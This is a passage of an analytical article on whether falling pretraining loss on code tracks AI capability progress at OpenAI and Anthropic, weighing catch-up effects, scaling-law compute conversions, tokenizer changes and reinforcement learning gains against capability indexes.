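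If the catch-up explanation is right, the recent rate is temporary, and the average over the whole record is a better guide. Roughly four years at 0.022 and nine months at 0.156 average about 0.04 a year, twice the old rate but about a quarter of the new one. Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Catch-up and a real acceleration could both be happening, though, and a few more months of data should help to tell them apart.

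Another problem with converting loss into effective compute is that the result depends on the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. In the scaling law behind the Direct Approach, the gap between a model's loss and a perfect predictor's is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. The table shows how fast effective pretraining compute would have to grow, for a model that starts the year with a loss of 0.9, to produce the two rates that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found. The starting loss and the perfect predictor's losses are invented.

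| Perfect predictor's loss | Loss falls by 0.022 a year | Loss falls by 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold a year | 7-fold a year |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| 0.7 | 2.1-fold a year | About 19,000-fold a year |

Growth of 19,000-fold a year is hard to believe, so either the perfect predictor's loss is well below 0.7 or this scaling law, which describes general text, doesn't fit OpenAI's code. Even the growth rates in the first two rows differ by more than half an order of magnitude a year. At the old rate of improvement, all three rows imply much slower growth than the fivefold a year that Epoch AI found for the physical compute behind leading language models. This fits the claim that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

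The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.9 per token would rise to 0.95 even if the model were no worse. That would hide about two years of improvement at the old rate. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

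Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his examples, which use Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points to GPT-4o, which had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored only 127. If AECI points are similar to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the current rate of 15 points a year.

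A forecaster who relied on loss would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025, when Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures sped up. In 2026 the same forecaster would have overestimated progress, because loss started falling much faster but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching acceleration.

In a note published on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll also describes, METR researchers suggested a reason for the mismatch. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and both indexes let them write at length. A model that gets better at using those extra tokens can score higher even if its loss hardly changes. Since the balance between better pretraining and better use of tokens has varied among OpenAI's models, a jump in either may not show up in the overall score. METR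 presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews notes of this type less thoroughly than its reports.

Capability data for individual companies support the idea that the gains from reinforcement learning have their own timing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up mostly because it got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research, which could keep growing as the models improve. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress is more likely to follow the pattern of OpenAI's after 2024 and continue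 at the faster rate without speeding up again.
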